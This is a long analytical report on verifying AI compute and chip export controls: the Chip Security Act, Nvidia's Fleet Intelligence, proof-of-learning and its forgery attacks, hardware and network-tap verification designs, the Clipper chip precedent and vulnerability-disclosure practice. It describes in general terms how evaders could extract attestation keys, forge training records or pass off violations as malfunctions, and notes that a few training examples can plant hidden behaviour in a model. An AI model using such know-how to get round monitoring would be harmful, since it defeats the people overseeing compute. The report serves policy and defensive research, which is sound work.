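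Even a firm duty of this kind would leave a gap, because it covers particular chips that may have gone missing. If a university team defeated a tracking mechanism on a chip it lawfully owned, the duty would probably not apply. The text also gives outside researchers no channel for reporting a flaw, and does not require a vendor that hears of one to inform BIS. BIS could then keep accepting evidence that the vendor knew was unreliable, as a verifier relying on Intel's attestations could have done for six months in 2025. Congress could close this gap by requiring vendors to tell BIS promptly about any credible report of a flaw.

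The regular assessments required by the text would do more to reveal weaknesses. Within two years of the Act becoming law, and annually for three years after that, the Secretary would have to assess how susceptible possible improvements are to tampering and estimate what it would cost to circumvent them at scale. Congress would then learn whether defeating a check is expensive enough to discourage smugglers.

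The Secretary would send the results to three congressional committees in an unclassified report, with a classified annex if needed. The text does not require anyone to publish the report or specify what belongs in the annex. The main report could sensibly give the overall cost of defeating the check, with the details of the methods in the annex. A foreign customer or an allied government could then judge how far to trust the check without learning how to defeat it. A low figure might encourage some smugglers to try, but Congress would need that figure to decide whether to pay for more inspections.

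The Secretary might not choose that division. The department that selected a tracking mechanism would also decide whether to classify evidence that the mechanism was easy to beat. Swire's warning that government agencies keep more secret than is good for society applies here.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post, also criticizes the bill's audit provisions. Rehman, who admits to having no legal experience, argues that inspectors should come at random or at very short notice, as they do in nuclear inspections, while the bill requires only "periodic" audits. Publishing this criticism did no harm, since no inspections had begun and legislators could still change the wording.

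Huizenga's text does not direct the Secretary to mandate location verification that needs physical changes to the hardware. The bill's supporters can therefore promise quick and cheap deployment, but this limits how well the first checks could work, because timing checks would have to rely on whatever protection for keys the chips already have.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

While Congress negotiated, Nvidia developed its own tracking tool. It announced the tool in December 2025 as an optional service for data-centre operators to monitor their chips' temperature, power use and faults. Customers install a small program, called an agent, on each server, and it sends readings to an online portal. The agent can read a chip's settings but not change them.

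The tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026 with attestation included. According to Nvidia, an online service checks each chip's attestation daily or on demand and returns a pass or a fail. These checks work only on the two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, can run the tool but not its attestation.

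Nvidia released the agent as open-source software "for auditability". Customers can read the code to see what it collects, and outside researchers can look for mistakes in it. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, but customers cannot audit the chip's internal protections by reading the agent's code.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool would let them verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia gave no starting date, list of covered chips or consequence for providers that refuse.

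Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide, and less than a quarter of those that smugglers may have taken to China in two years. Coverage should grow, partly because honest companies have a reason to cooperate. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes a sales executive at a server company with a hub in Malaysia who would gladly adopt the tool if it helped to win approval for sales.

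Nvidia has not explained how Fleet Intelligence determines a chip's location. Its May description refers to groups of machines "enrolled in the same physical or cloud location", which could mean that the operator supplies the location. In that case, the tool would resemble the inventory systems that CSET found insufficiently secure. If it instead times replies from trusted servers, it would be using the one remote method that passed CSET's assessment. BIS needs to know which method the tool uses before relying heavily on its reports, and Nvidia could publish the answer without helping smugglers.

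### China's complaint about backdoors

Foreign buyers also want to know what tracking technology their chips contain. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with US limits on sales to China. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to enter or control a system. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips but published no technical evidence that the H20 had a backdoor.

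Nvidia denied the allegation. In its December announcement of the monitoring service, it repeated that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. The dispute resembled the fight over the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip with built-in access for the US government.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act have tried to answer the same fear. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. But Huizenga's June text says only that nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require a kill switch or anything that meaningfully undermines a chip's cybersecurity. It doesn't ban such features, and a suspicious foreign buyer would notice that.

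Making the agent that performs location checks open source helps people find flaws, and it also lets any buyer inspect the code. This matters because Chinese officials have no reason to accept an American company's assurances. Inspecting the code would not settle what is inside the chip, but it would at least limit the argument to the parts that remain closed.

### A secret tactic and a published weakness

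Two weeks after China summoned Nvidia, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips that they considered at high risk of diversion to China. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes the report, which relied on two people with direct knowledge. The trackers travelled with the shipments and were not part of the chips' design, but the news was still awkward for Nvidia, which had just denied any hidden tracking.

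A secret tracker is like the concealed camera in Swire's theory. It works best when the target does not know about it, and no patch can make it secret again once it is disclosed. The Reuters story therefore did some damage to enforcement, though probably less than it might seem, because some smugglers already suspected the tactic. Reuters also described a US criminal complaint in which one alleged smuggler told another to check servers for trackers. The authorities could still keep secret which shipments they had chosen, so smugglers now had to worry about all of them.

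Voters and companies had a legitimate interest in learning that the government was secretly tracking commercial goods, but details of what the devices looked like and where agents had hidden them would have helped only smugglers.

Researchers who published a weakness in location checks in 2026 had a stronger case. They pointed out that a check based on a stored key works only if the chip's owner cannot extract the key, and they proposed a repair called GPU fingerprinting. Factories cannot make two chips exactly alike, and small physical differences affect how each one behaves. A verifier could record these differences before a chip is sold and use them to recognise it later, so having the key would no longer be enough to pass the check.

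This publication did little to help smugglers, since TEE.fail had already shown that a chip's owner could extract keys from server processors. It also gave designers a possible solution, fingerprinting, while Congress was still deciding what to require. Fingerprinting would need independent testing before anyone relied on it, because the owner controls the chip and the conditions it runs in.

Nvidia, Martin and Voltgrid News mention no public break of Fleet Intelligence, but this is only weak evidence that it is secure. Its attestation became generally available in May 2026, so researchers have had little time to examine it. The TEE.fail team had already passed a related Nvidia check in the laboratory without the protection that the check was supposed to confirm. Anyone who finds a flaw in Fleet Intelligence should tell both Nvidia, which can repair the software, and BIS, which will have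 to decide whether to keep accepting its reports.

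## Verification designs criticised before anyone relies on them

Nvidia has already released its tracking tool, but most other ways of verifying AI compute are still research proposals, which their designers can change cheaply. Changes cost far more once the hardware is in use. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. This is a strong reason to find flaws early, and the history of a scheme called proof-of-learning supports doing so.

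### Proof-of-learning and its repairs

Developers train a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps. In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed that a developer save the weights at regular intervals and record which data it used in between. A verifier could load one saved copy, repeat the steps to the next and compare the results. By repeating only a sample of the intervals, the verifier could gain confidence that the developer had trained the model as claimed. Jia's team wanted to settle disputes over who owned a model and to check training that one party did on another's behalf. The method also suits AI agreements, and Baker and colleagues include a version of it in their plan.

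Fang, Jia and colleagues explain in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) that repeating the steps rarely reproduces the saved copy exactly. The verifier therefore has to accept any result within a chosen distance of the saved copy. It will reject honest developers if this limit is too tight and accept dishonest ones if it is too loose.

Later papers showed that a dishonest developer could forge these records with less computation than training requires. Jia, who had led the original work, co-wrote one of these papers. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody could make the scheme provably robust without a better understanding of how training works. They called for better models of the random variation in training and described cryptographic commitments as promising. A commitment fixes the contents of a record in advance without revealing them, so the developer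 cannot rewrite it later.

Much of the variation comes from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. It adds 4 to 1,000, rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, adds another 4 and gets 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds up to 1,010. AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, and different chips and software group them differently.

In 2026 several teams tried to remove the variation instead of tolerating it. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, studied inference (running a finished model). Repeated runs matched bit for bit when the chip model, software versions and a few settings stayed the same, except in certain routines where parts of the chip add their results in whatever order they finish. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduced the exact results of several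 Nvidia chips running a small language model. If the owner discloses its settings, a verifier can require an exact match instead of accepting a close one. Most of the settings rarely change, but the number of requests a chip handles at once does, so the owner would have to log it as the chip runs.

Training is harder to repeat, because each step depends on all the steps before it. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.6-billion-parameter model whose training anyone can check one step at a time on different kinds of hardware, including Apple computers. The team fixed the order of every sum and made all the hardware follow the same rounding rules. No single machine could feasibly repeat the whole run, so many volunteers would each check some of the steps. Donaghy and colleagues argue that approximate methods such as proof-of-learning could miss hidden behaviour that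 a developer had planted, since a few pieces of training data are enough to plant it. They also published the model and all its data. A commercial laboratory or a government would refuse to do this, so a verifier would have to run the same checks inside a secure facility.

*ReplayAudit* (2026) applies exact repetition to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The method reproduced all 2,100 steps tested on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, and made each step take roughly 9% to 13% longer. All these tests used models far smaller than the most advanced ones.

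Other researchers doubt that exact repetition will be practical. *OVIG* (2026) calls it difficult to deploy in training systems optimised for speed, and proposes a tolerance based on experiments. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists what an operator must record, from software versions to the order of requests, and warns that even a complete record does not guarantee an identical result.

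Proof-of-learning is much more useful when training can be repeated exactly, because forgers can no longer exploit the tolerance for small differences. It still cannot show whether the owner's chips also did undeclared work.

The critics' papers did little harm, because no agreement relied on the records and no evader could gain by forging them. The papers also changed later designs. Baker and colleagues list detecting forged records among the problems researchers must solve before states can rely on this kind of check. If the critics had not published, a later agreement might have adopted the 2021 version.

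### Designs meant to withstand publication

Some designers assume from the start that evaders will know how their systems work. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) is a proposed device that would sit beside an AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. Its "guarantee processor" would monitor all instructions and data entering and leaving the chip. The device could report what the chip had done or block work that broke an agreement. The parties could update its software as the rules changed. The designers want the whole system to be open source so that rival states can audit it before they accept it.

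Open designs may also attract more testing. An interviewee told Baker and colleagues about a hardware-security laboratory that does 90% of its attack testing on open-source systems, because they are easier to study and their makers tend to be more willing to respond.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) calls the open design's guarantee processor a single point of failure, and adds that nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down. An evader would have the chip in its own building, as the attackers did in TEE.fail, and could defeat the whole device by defeating either the processor or its enclosure. Ansari thinks governance hardware should reliably reveal tampering, which is the standard that nuclear inspectors work to, but does not have to make tampering impossible.

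In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya proposes a plan that avoids shared chips and recommends that researchers give much lower priority to building advanced processors that two rival states could both trust. Devices on the network cables would compute hashes of the traffic entering and leaving a group of servers and send the verifier only the hashes, while the owner kept the traffic. The verifier would later pick hashes at random, and the owner would have to feed the matching traffic into computers in a sealed room in its own data centre. These computers would repeat the work and check it against the rules.

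At least three sets of computers would do this checking: one trusted by the owner, one by the verifier and one by a third party. No result would leave the room unless the sets agreed on it. The two sides would need to jointly inspect only simple parts with no digital logic, such as splitters made of fused glass fibre that copy a light signal. The plan also depends on guards, cameras and random inspections to stop anyone swapping or rewiring the equipment.

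Publishing this design does little to help evaders, because the verifier chooses its samples at random and evaders still can't know which records it will ask for. If a share *p* of the work breaks the rules and the verifier checks *n* samples, its chance of catching at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When 1% of the work breaks the rules, that chance is 63% with 100 checks and 95% with 300. But the formula assumes that the verifier recognises every violation it examines, so taking more samples will not help if evaders find a way to make violations look legitimate.

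Random errors are a further difficulty, because a failed check might mean either cheating or a computer malfunction. Cankaya warns that deterrence weakens if an evader can pass off violations as malfunctions, while an agreement would quickly collapse if the verifier treated every malfunction as cheating. The parties would need to test the system for common false alarms and agree beforehand on how to investigate them.

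### How layers limit the damage from one flaw

Three of Baker and colleagues' six layers are technical: chip features, network taps and power sensors. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. Each layer would test all four claims that a verifier needs to check, so any one of them could verify compliance alone if fully developed.

Combining verification layers catches more violations and limits the damage when one layer fails. Suppose each of six layers has a 30% chance of catching a particular violation, independently of the others. The chance that all six miss it is 0.7⁶, or about 12%, so the regime catches it about 88% of the time. If someone publishes a flaw that disables one layer, the remaining five still catch it about 83% of the time, whereas a regime that relied only on the disabled layer would go from 30% to zero.

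Layers also reduce the harm when a flaw stays secret. If only the evader knows about it, the other parties believe the regime catches 88% of violations when it catches 83%. That is a small mistake compared with trusting a single check that no longer works. They would still benefit from learning of the flaw, because they could then strengthen another layer.

This arithmetic depends on the layers failing independently. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the evader has found one weakness that defeats all six. The chance of missing the violation becomes 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.12), or about 29%, so the regime catches only 71% of violations. Adding more layers with the same weakness could never raise that figure above 80%. Publishing a shared weakness therefore does much more damage than publishing a flaw in one layer, but the verifier needs to know about it more urgently because it overestimates its own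 reliability by much more.

The six layers share some weaknesses. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and some intelligence work all depend on people knowing about a violation and revealing it. A small, loyal and closely watched group could weaken all three layers at once. Baker and colleagues add that these layers may become less effective as AI takes over the work of human engineers. The network taps and power sensors need trusted computers to analyse what they collect, so a flaw in those computers could affect both.

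*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested the sensor layer and found that power measurements alone put only a weak limit on hidden computing, although repeating the declared work makes them more informative. Baker had led the six-layer report, so a designer of the scheme helped to test part of it and published a disappointing result.

Layers can also protect one another. A whistleblower programme makes the chip features harder to defeat, because tampering with chips takes people with specialist skills, and any of them might report it. Under the MIRI plan, the computers in the sealed room would have independently sourced components and as little common code as possible, to avoid shared weaknesses. Cankaya acknowledges that the cross-checks would fail if the computers had the same vulnerability.

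### Whether published lists of weaknesses help evaders

Several of these reports describe possible attacks alongside the designs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses the feasibility, possible attacks and open questions for each mechanism, drawing on an August 2024 workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. Ansari does something similar for 20 mechanisms. The appendices by Baker and colleagues set out attacks and countermeasures together. *ReplayAudit* reports tests in which the researchers left out parts of their record one at a time and looked for cheating that then went unnoticed.

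Researchers have practical reasons to publish the weaknesses of these designs. Ansari complains that policy proposals often invoke chip-based controls without addressing whether anyone can build them or what kind of adversary they could resist. A legislator who reads only the promised benefits may fund the wrong mechanism. O'Gara and colleagues stress that changes to AI hardware take years to reach the market, so research cannot wait until a government needs the result. Cankaya published the MIRI plan as a working draft to provoke corrections, and wanted critics to attack it "on the drawing board" before anyone attacked it in a laboratory. The second version acknowledges feedback from readers of the first, including Baker and Scher.

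Baker and colleagues also see a case for secrecy. Openness lets outsiders test a mechanism and lets rival states trust it, but it may also help owners fool it, especially if there is too little time to fix every weakness. They suggest making some details public and keeping others confidential, so that evaders have to worry about methods they do not know. Their summary of unsolved problems covers only the three technical layers, and they say they left out the other three partly because their research is unclassified. This division makes sense because outside engineers can improve a network tap if they know its faults, but they can do little to improve an intelligence agency's sources. Naming the gaps in those sources could also help an evader avoid detection.

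A major power would probably learn very little from a general list of weaknesses. Its specialists can read the same designs, and Cankaya expects such an adversary to build replicas and test its attacks on them in secret. A smaller evader might learn more, but it would have no working system to attack, and the final design may differ from the one the list describes.

That protection ends once a company deploys the proposed mechanism. O'Gara and colleagues included location verification among their mechanisms in 2025, and Nvidia now promises it as part of its tracking tool. A list of its weaknesses that was harmless when written could help smugglers if Nvidia deployed the mechanism without fixing them. Governments should therefore test a mechanism against every published attack before they rely on it. Withholding the list would make that test less thorough without removing the weaknesses.

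### Who should do the testing

Baker and colleagues recommend that developers build and pilot a mechanism, then have the world's best specialists attack it to find its flaws, a practice called red-teaming, before manufacturing it in large numbers. They suggest that intelligence agencies could do the red-teaming, or that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could run an international competition.

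An intelligence agency has the skills to imitate a hostile state, but if it finds a flaw in equipment that its rivals will also use, it may keep the flaw secret for its own use. Entrants in a public competition, by contrast, would have a strong incentive to reveal what they found. An agreement could use both kinds of tester. If agencies from rival states tested the same equipment separately, neither could count on being the only one to know about a flaw.

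Chip companies have done less of this testing than their importance would suggest. Hardware-security academics told Baker and colleagues in 2024 that companies rarely ask leading research laboratories to attack their products. At the time Nvidia had no bug bounty programme. Companies that had one seldom offered more than $100,000 even for a critical hardware flaw, while a state or a smuggling network might pay far more.

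Specialists also need to learn how this problem differs from their usual work. Several security experts told Baker and colleagues that AI verification is unlike the threats they normally study, because the chip's designer, manufacturer, owner and user might all collude against the verifier. On 17 May 2026 the AI safety organisations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held a verification workshop, AViD, alongside a major computer-security conference. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), and the organisers put the talks online.

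Participants discussed most of the technical methods in the six-layer plan, as well as zero-knowledge proofs. The workshop's summary concludes that reliable assurance will probably require combining methods that fail in different ways, and that many of the methods are not ready to deploy at scale. It also suggests open-source designs for sensors, so that an owner can check that they collect only what the parties agreed to. Nuclear inspectors have tried building equipment openly for the same reason.

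Much of the discussion concerned the more modest goal of proving which version of a model is running. Current methods can probably do this, and AI companies want it to protect against insiders who might tamper with a model. It would give researchers a working system to attack years before a treaty depended on one. But a company that wants to catch disloyal staff will cooperate with the check, so success with companies would not show that the method could withstand a government trying to defeat it.

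## The Clipper chip, 1993 to 1996

In April 1993 the US government announced an encryption chip that would keep phone calls private but let police listen with a court order. The police access had to work inside equipment that belonged to the people under surveillance, much as a check on AI chips has to work inside the owner's data centre. A year later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to defeat that access and published it. By 1996 the government had turned to other plans. Objections from American technology companies probably did more to end the chip than Blaze's paper did, though some people credit the paper.

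### How the plan worked

The Clipper chip used Skipjack, a secret cipher designed by the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency. Every chip had its own key. Two federal agencies would each hold half of a copy in escrow, meaning that they would release it only under set conditions. At the start of a call, the chip would send an encrypted copy of that call's key. Police with a court order could obtain both halves of the chip's key, decrypt the call's key and listen.

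*Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) traces the plan to a telephone accessory that AT&T announced in 1992, which would encrypt calls and give police no way to decrypt them. Officials persuaded the company to use Clipper instead, and promised to buy a significant number of the new devices. Other companies could ignore the chip, but export rules gave them a reason to adopt it. The government treated encryption as a munition and would not license exports of products with strong encryption that it couldn't decrypt, but companies could export Clipper products freely.

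Keeping the cipher secret protected police access more than it protected users. Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993), in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, concluded that Skipjack would stay strong even if its design were public, so it met Kerckhoffs's principle. But anyone who knew the design could build compatible devices without police access. They also thought publishing the design would reveal classified techniques.

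These five reviewers were outside experts whom the government had invited to address suspicions of a hidden way into the cipher. Gomes (1993) reported in *Critics Belittle Data Security Probe* that officials had asked 11 people and six had declined. The reviewers had to obtain a security clearance and report publicly without revealing how the cipher worked. They ran some tests of their own, but a full evaluation would have taken many years, so they concentrated on reviewing how the NSA had designed and tested Skipjack. They found no significant risk that someone could break it with a shortcut, or by trying every key in the next 30 to 40 years.

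Jim Bidzos, whose company sold a competing form of encryption, told Gomes that the review would be of limited value because there were "a million other places" to tamper with the system. He had a commercial motive, but the panel's July 1993 report did cover only the cipher and left the rest of the system to a later report. The flaw Blaze found was in the mechanism for police access, which the panel had not yet judged. A confidential review of an AI chip could mislead people in the same way if the reviewers approved the cryptography before anyone had tested the features a verifier relies on.

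### What the NSA knew before publication

The NSA helped Blaze more than its reputation would suggest. When its staff briefed AT&T's research laboratory, he and a colleague asked, half jokingly, whether they could post a summary online, and the staff agreed. A week after the post, the agency invited Blaze to its headquarters. It gave him prototype cards containing a related chip, intended for email and computer files, and agreed that he could publish his results. He experimented with a card and found that people could use the chip's encryption without the government being able to read their messages.

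Blaze showed the NSA his work before the public saw it. He recalls that he wrote the paper in April 1994 and sent a copy to his contacts there because he didn't want to surprise anyone, and that they were "extremely good natured about it". In the paper, *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, Blaze (1994) thanks members of the agency for their openness in reviewing the results. Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a study of why the policy failed, say that the NSA trusted him with a prototype after he had found the flaw. But the 1994 paper shows that he had the prototype before he found the flaw, so the agency's cooperation made the discovery possible.

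Blaze planned to present the paper at a conference in November, but the *New York Times* put the story on its front page on 2 June. Markoff (1994) wrote in *Flaw Discovered in Federal Plan for Wiretapping* that Blaze had made the draft available to the newspaper that week. Blaze remembers that somebody else, whom he never identified, had sent Markoff a copy in May. Four days after the story ran, Blaze put a draft online and announced it in *Paper available via ftp* (Blaze, 1994).

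Some AT&T executives could not understand why an employee would publish flaws in technology the company was selling. The research laboratory's managers defended him, arguing that a scientist's job was to tell the truth. A company spokesman said the findings "should be helpful" to the government, according to a June 1994 press report archived by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group.

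Keeping the paper secret might not have protected the chip for long. Blaze credits Ken Shirriff with independently noticing a central part of the weakness and posting it to a public discussion group in January 1994, months before the *Times* story.

### The government's reply

On the day of the story, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had worked with the NSA on Clipper, acknowledged the flaw in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*. It said that government researchers had known someone could disable the police access and had accepted this, because disabling it would take "substantial time and trouble". NIST argued that a criminal would more likely buy a different encryption device or add a second layer of encryption. It also said that the flaw did not expose users' messages to anyone, and that nobody had to use the chip.

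Outside experts disagreed about how much this mattered. Dorothy Denning, a member of the review panel and a supporter of Clipper, told Markoff that the flaw did not undermine the chip but that it was "good to know what the vulnerabilities are". Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptographer who had read the draft, said the government was counting on most criminals not to bother. He gave some support to that assumption by citing Oliver North, a security-conscious White House aide who forgot that backup tapes preserved his emails.

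NIST's reply was strongest on phone calls, which were perhaps the government's richest source of wiretap intelligence. Blaze agreed that his methods were too slow to be of much use for calls. The reply was weaker on email and stored files, which it did not discuss. Blaze warned that a skilled person could write modified software and distribute it over the internet, allowing others to evade the police with little or no skill.

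The reply also weakened the case for Clipper. If criminals could easily choose other encryption, even a flawless chip would do little to help police. Critics had been asking since 1993 why a criminal would use a system that the government had announced it could read.

If NIST was right that the designers already knew of the flaw, they learned little from the paper. It was more useful to companies and members of Congress who had to decide whether to support the chip. The technical details also had some value because experts needed them to check officials' arguments about how hard evasion would be. Publication did little harm to the police at that stage because few people had Clipper devices. Federal agencies had begun ordering phones, but the government could still change its plans. Blaze told Markoff that several simple changes could correct the flaw, though they might force the government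 to restart the design. He reported in his paper that the NSA intended to discourage such attacks in later versions.

### Whether publication killed the chip

A 2025 mailing-list post, *NSA's Clint Brooks retrospective on key escrow*, still calls the ease of defeating the chip, together with the spread of encryption software, the "death knell" of the effort. This is hard to accept for the policy as a whole, because it continued after the chip. According to *It Came From Planet Clipper*, the Clinton administration next proposed escrow in software. In July 1996 it proposed that trusted private companies hold the keys, and in October it offered easier export terms to companies that promised to develop such systems. Jarvis and Martin find the policy still active in 1997, three years after Blaze's paper.

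The study interviewed 11 people who had taken part in the dispute, including former officials, industry lobbyists and privacy campaigners. None named Blaze's work as the deciding factor, and most said industry played the largest role. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". The interviews are good evidence about the policy, but they took place in 2021, about 80% of the people approached did not take part, and one question about private cryptographers used someone else's work as its example. The study also explains why the government gave up on escrow, a broader question than why the chip failed.

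Industry's main argument was that foreign customers would refuse products that the US government could read. A software trade group counted 143 foreign encryption products on the world market in June 1993, against 133 American ones, so buyers already had plenty of alternatives a year before Blaze's paper. In October 1997 the European Commission rejected escrow, which ended hopes of an international system that would not disadvantage American companies. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer when Clipper was announced, told Jarvis and Martin that nobody had looked closely at industry's prediction of lost sales. Even if the companies exaggerated, foreign competition explains why they kept fighting every version of the policy, including versions that did not use the chip.

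Weak demand explains the failure of the chip itself better than its security flaws do. AT&T was the only company that made a full product with it, and the device cost more than $1,000. By then software could encrypt messages at almost no extra cost, while Clipper required special hardware, which would have been a disadvantage even if the chip had been perfectly secure.

Public opposition also began before the flaw was known. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* describes an immediate backlash in 1993 from technical experts, privacy advocates and industry that grew into a coalition across the political spectrum. Ten days after Markoff's story, the New York Times editorial *A Closer Look on Wiretapping* (1994) found neither of the administration's two proposals for preserving wiretaps satisfactory. Richard George, a former NSA technical director, told Jarvis and Martin that court rulings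 and anger over privacy had brought the policy down, and that industry had little influence. Baker, however, doubted that privacy groups could have won without industry's money and lobbying.

Blaze thinks his paper may have hastened the chip's end, but that key escrow would have failed even with a more secure chip, because of the cost and the danger of storing so many people's keys in one place. That is the most plausible explanation. His finding gave opponents a new argument when the chip had one manufacturer and few willing buyers. It may help explain why the government abandoned the hardware sooner, but not why it abandoned escrow.

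### Clipper in the argument over AI chips

Opponents of chip tracking often call it a second Clipper. In August 2025, Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* cited Clipper as a warning against building controls into hardware. The same month, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) cited it as a precedent for American surveillance through chips. Even supporters of governance features in AI chips treat Clipper as an example to avoid. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) called it "infamous" while recommending more research on such features.

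Blaze's methods let users keep the government from reading their messages, and he wrote that none of them let an attacker read anyone's messages. Some critics get this backwards. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* says that the flaw "allowed unauthorized access" through the backdoor. Critics had good reason to fear that intruders might steal the stored keys, but Blaze's discovery is not evidence that anyone could.

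Supporters answer that location checks would not give anyone access to data. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund adds that timing checks could be introduced through a software update, without new hardware, and that companies would control the process openly, whereas a secret programme would be run by the government. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* also reports the reply that ordinary phones already have location features.

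The point about data is correct, but it removes the main privacy objection only for location checks. Other proposed mechanisms would examine what a chip is computing. Discussing Clipper in this context, O'Gara and colleagues warn that people could misuse such reporting to obtain sensitive information, though they think it is unclear how much this would add to existing digital surveillance. The absence of new hardware also avoids much of the expense that made Clipper unattractive.

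Tracking would be more coercive than Clipper in one respect, because the Chip Security Act would require some form of check, while companies could decline to use Clipper.

The comparison holds fairly well for foreign customers, who may distrust equipment that reports to an American company or government. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy expects some to turn to other suppliers, including Chinese ones. But advanced AI chips have few substitutes, while buyers in 1993 could choose among more than a hundred foreign encryption products. Distrust may therefore hurt AI chip sales less than it hurt Clipper's prospects.

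The closest parallel, which critics seldom mention, is Blaze's point that the police were a third party to an encrypted conversation and could do little to protect their interests once the devices were in users' hands. A verifier that relies on a chip in somebody else's data centre has the same problem. NIST's reply also offers the verifier little reassurance. Few people had a reason to attack Clipper in 1994 because a criminal could use other encryption, but a smuggler who wants the most advanced AI chips has to defeat whatever check comes with them.

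## Software flaws: disclosure rules and what attackers do after publication

Blaze let the NSA read his paper before he published it. Software researchers now routinely give such advance notice and set a deadline for publication, and two decades of studies have measured what attackers do once a flaw is public. Publication leads to earlier attacks, but it also makes vendors fix the flaw faster. For most software, an embargo of a few months followed by publication is a good compromise. It suits AI chips less well if nobody can patch them, because the flaw then has to stay secret for years.

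### From report to publication

Coordinated disclosure begins when a researcher privately reports a flaw to the company or project that maintains the software. Both sides then observe an embargo while the maintainer confirms the flaw and writes and tests a fix. On an agreed day the maintainer releases the fix with a public notice, and the researcher publishes the details then or a few weeks later. If many products contain the same code, the maintainer may give other companies the fix in advance so that they can all release it on the same day.

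The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 describes how a vendor should receive reports of flaws, keep in touch with the finder and publish notices. It sets no deadline for making a flaw public, so the parties have to agree on one. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) is for people who maintain software written in the PHP programming language, often unpaid. It recommends answering a report quickly and promising only what the maintainer can deliver. It also warns that GitHub's form for private reports has no field for an embargo or a disclosure date, so the maintainer and the reporter have to agree on the timing themselves.

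Researchers introduced disclosure deadlines because some vendors left reported flaws unfixed for months or years. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that handles reports affecting many vendors, normally publishes after 45 days, whether or not a fix exists. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. If the vendor meets that deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, to give users time to install the fix. Project Zero allows only seven days for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting.

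In July 2025 Project Zero began testing an additional step. About a week after reporting a flaw, it publishes the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. The team mainly wanted to reach companies that build other people's code into their own products and are slow to pass on fixes. A verifier of AI chips is in a similar position, because it depends on someone else's fix and has to decide what to do until that fix arrives. If the TEE.fail researchers had followed this practice in April 2025, a verifier would have known six months earlier that Intel had an unresolved report about its server processors. The notice would not have revealed that the flaw concerned attestation, but the verifier could have asked what it was about.

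Researchers have had fewer established channels for reporting flaws in AI models than for reporting flaws in other software. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws and asked AI companies to protect good-faith researchers from legal action. It also proposed a shared centre that would pass each report to everyone affected, since a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another company's model. A similar centre for AI compute could send reports of chip flaws to verifiers, such as export-control agencies and any treaty body, as well as to the manufacturer. But it would hold details of unrepaired flaws in equipment that rival states rely on, and those states would have trouble agreeing on who should run the centre.

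### When governments learn first

Some governments require early notice of flaws. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have given companies 48 hours to report a flaw in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The rules also generally bar researchers from publishing a flaw before the vendor has a fix, and they prohibit sharing details of an unpublished flaw with any foreign organisation or person except the product's vendor. In *Sleight of Hand*, written for the Atlantic Council think tank, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) found that the ministry shares companies' reports with other bodies, including the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency.

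The Chinese ministry has punished at least one company for reporting a flaw to it too late. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, and followed the usual practice of coordinated disclosure by reporting it to the American foundation that maintains the software. The ministry then suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months.

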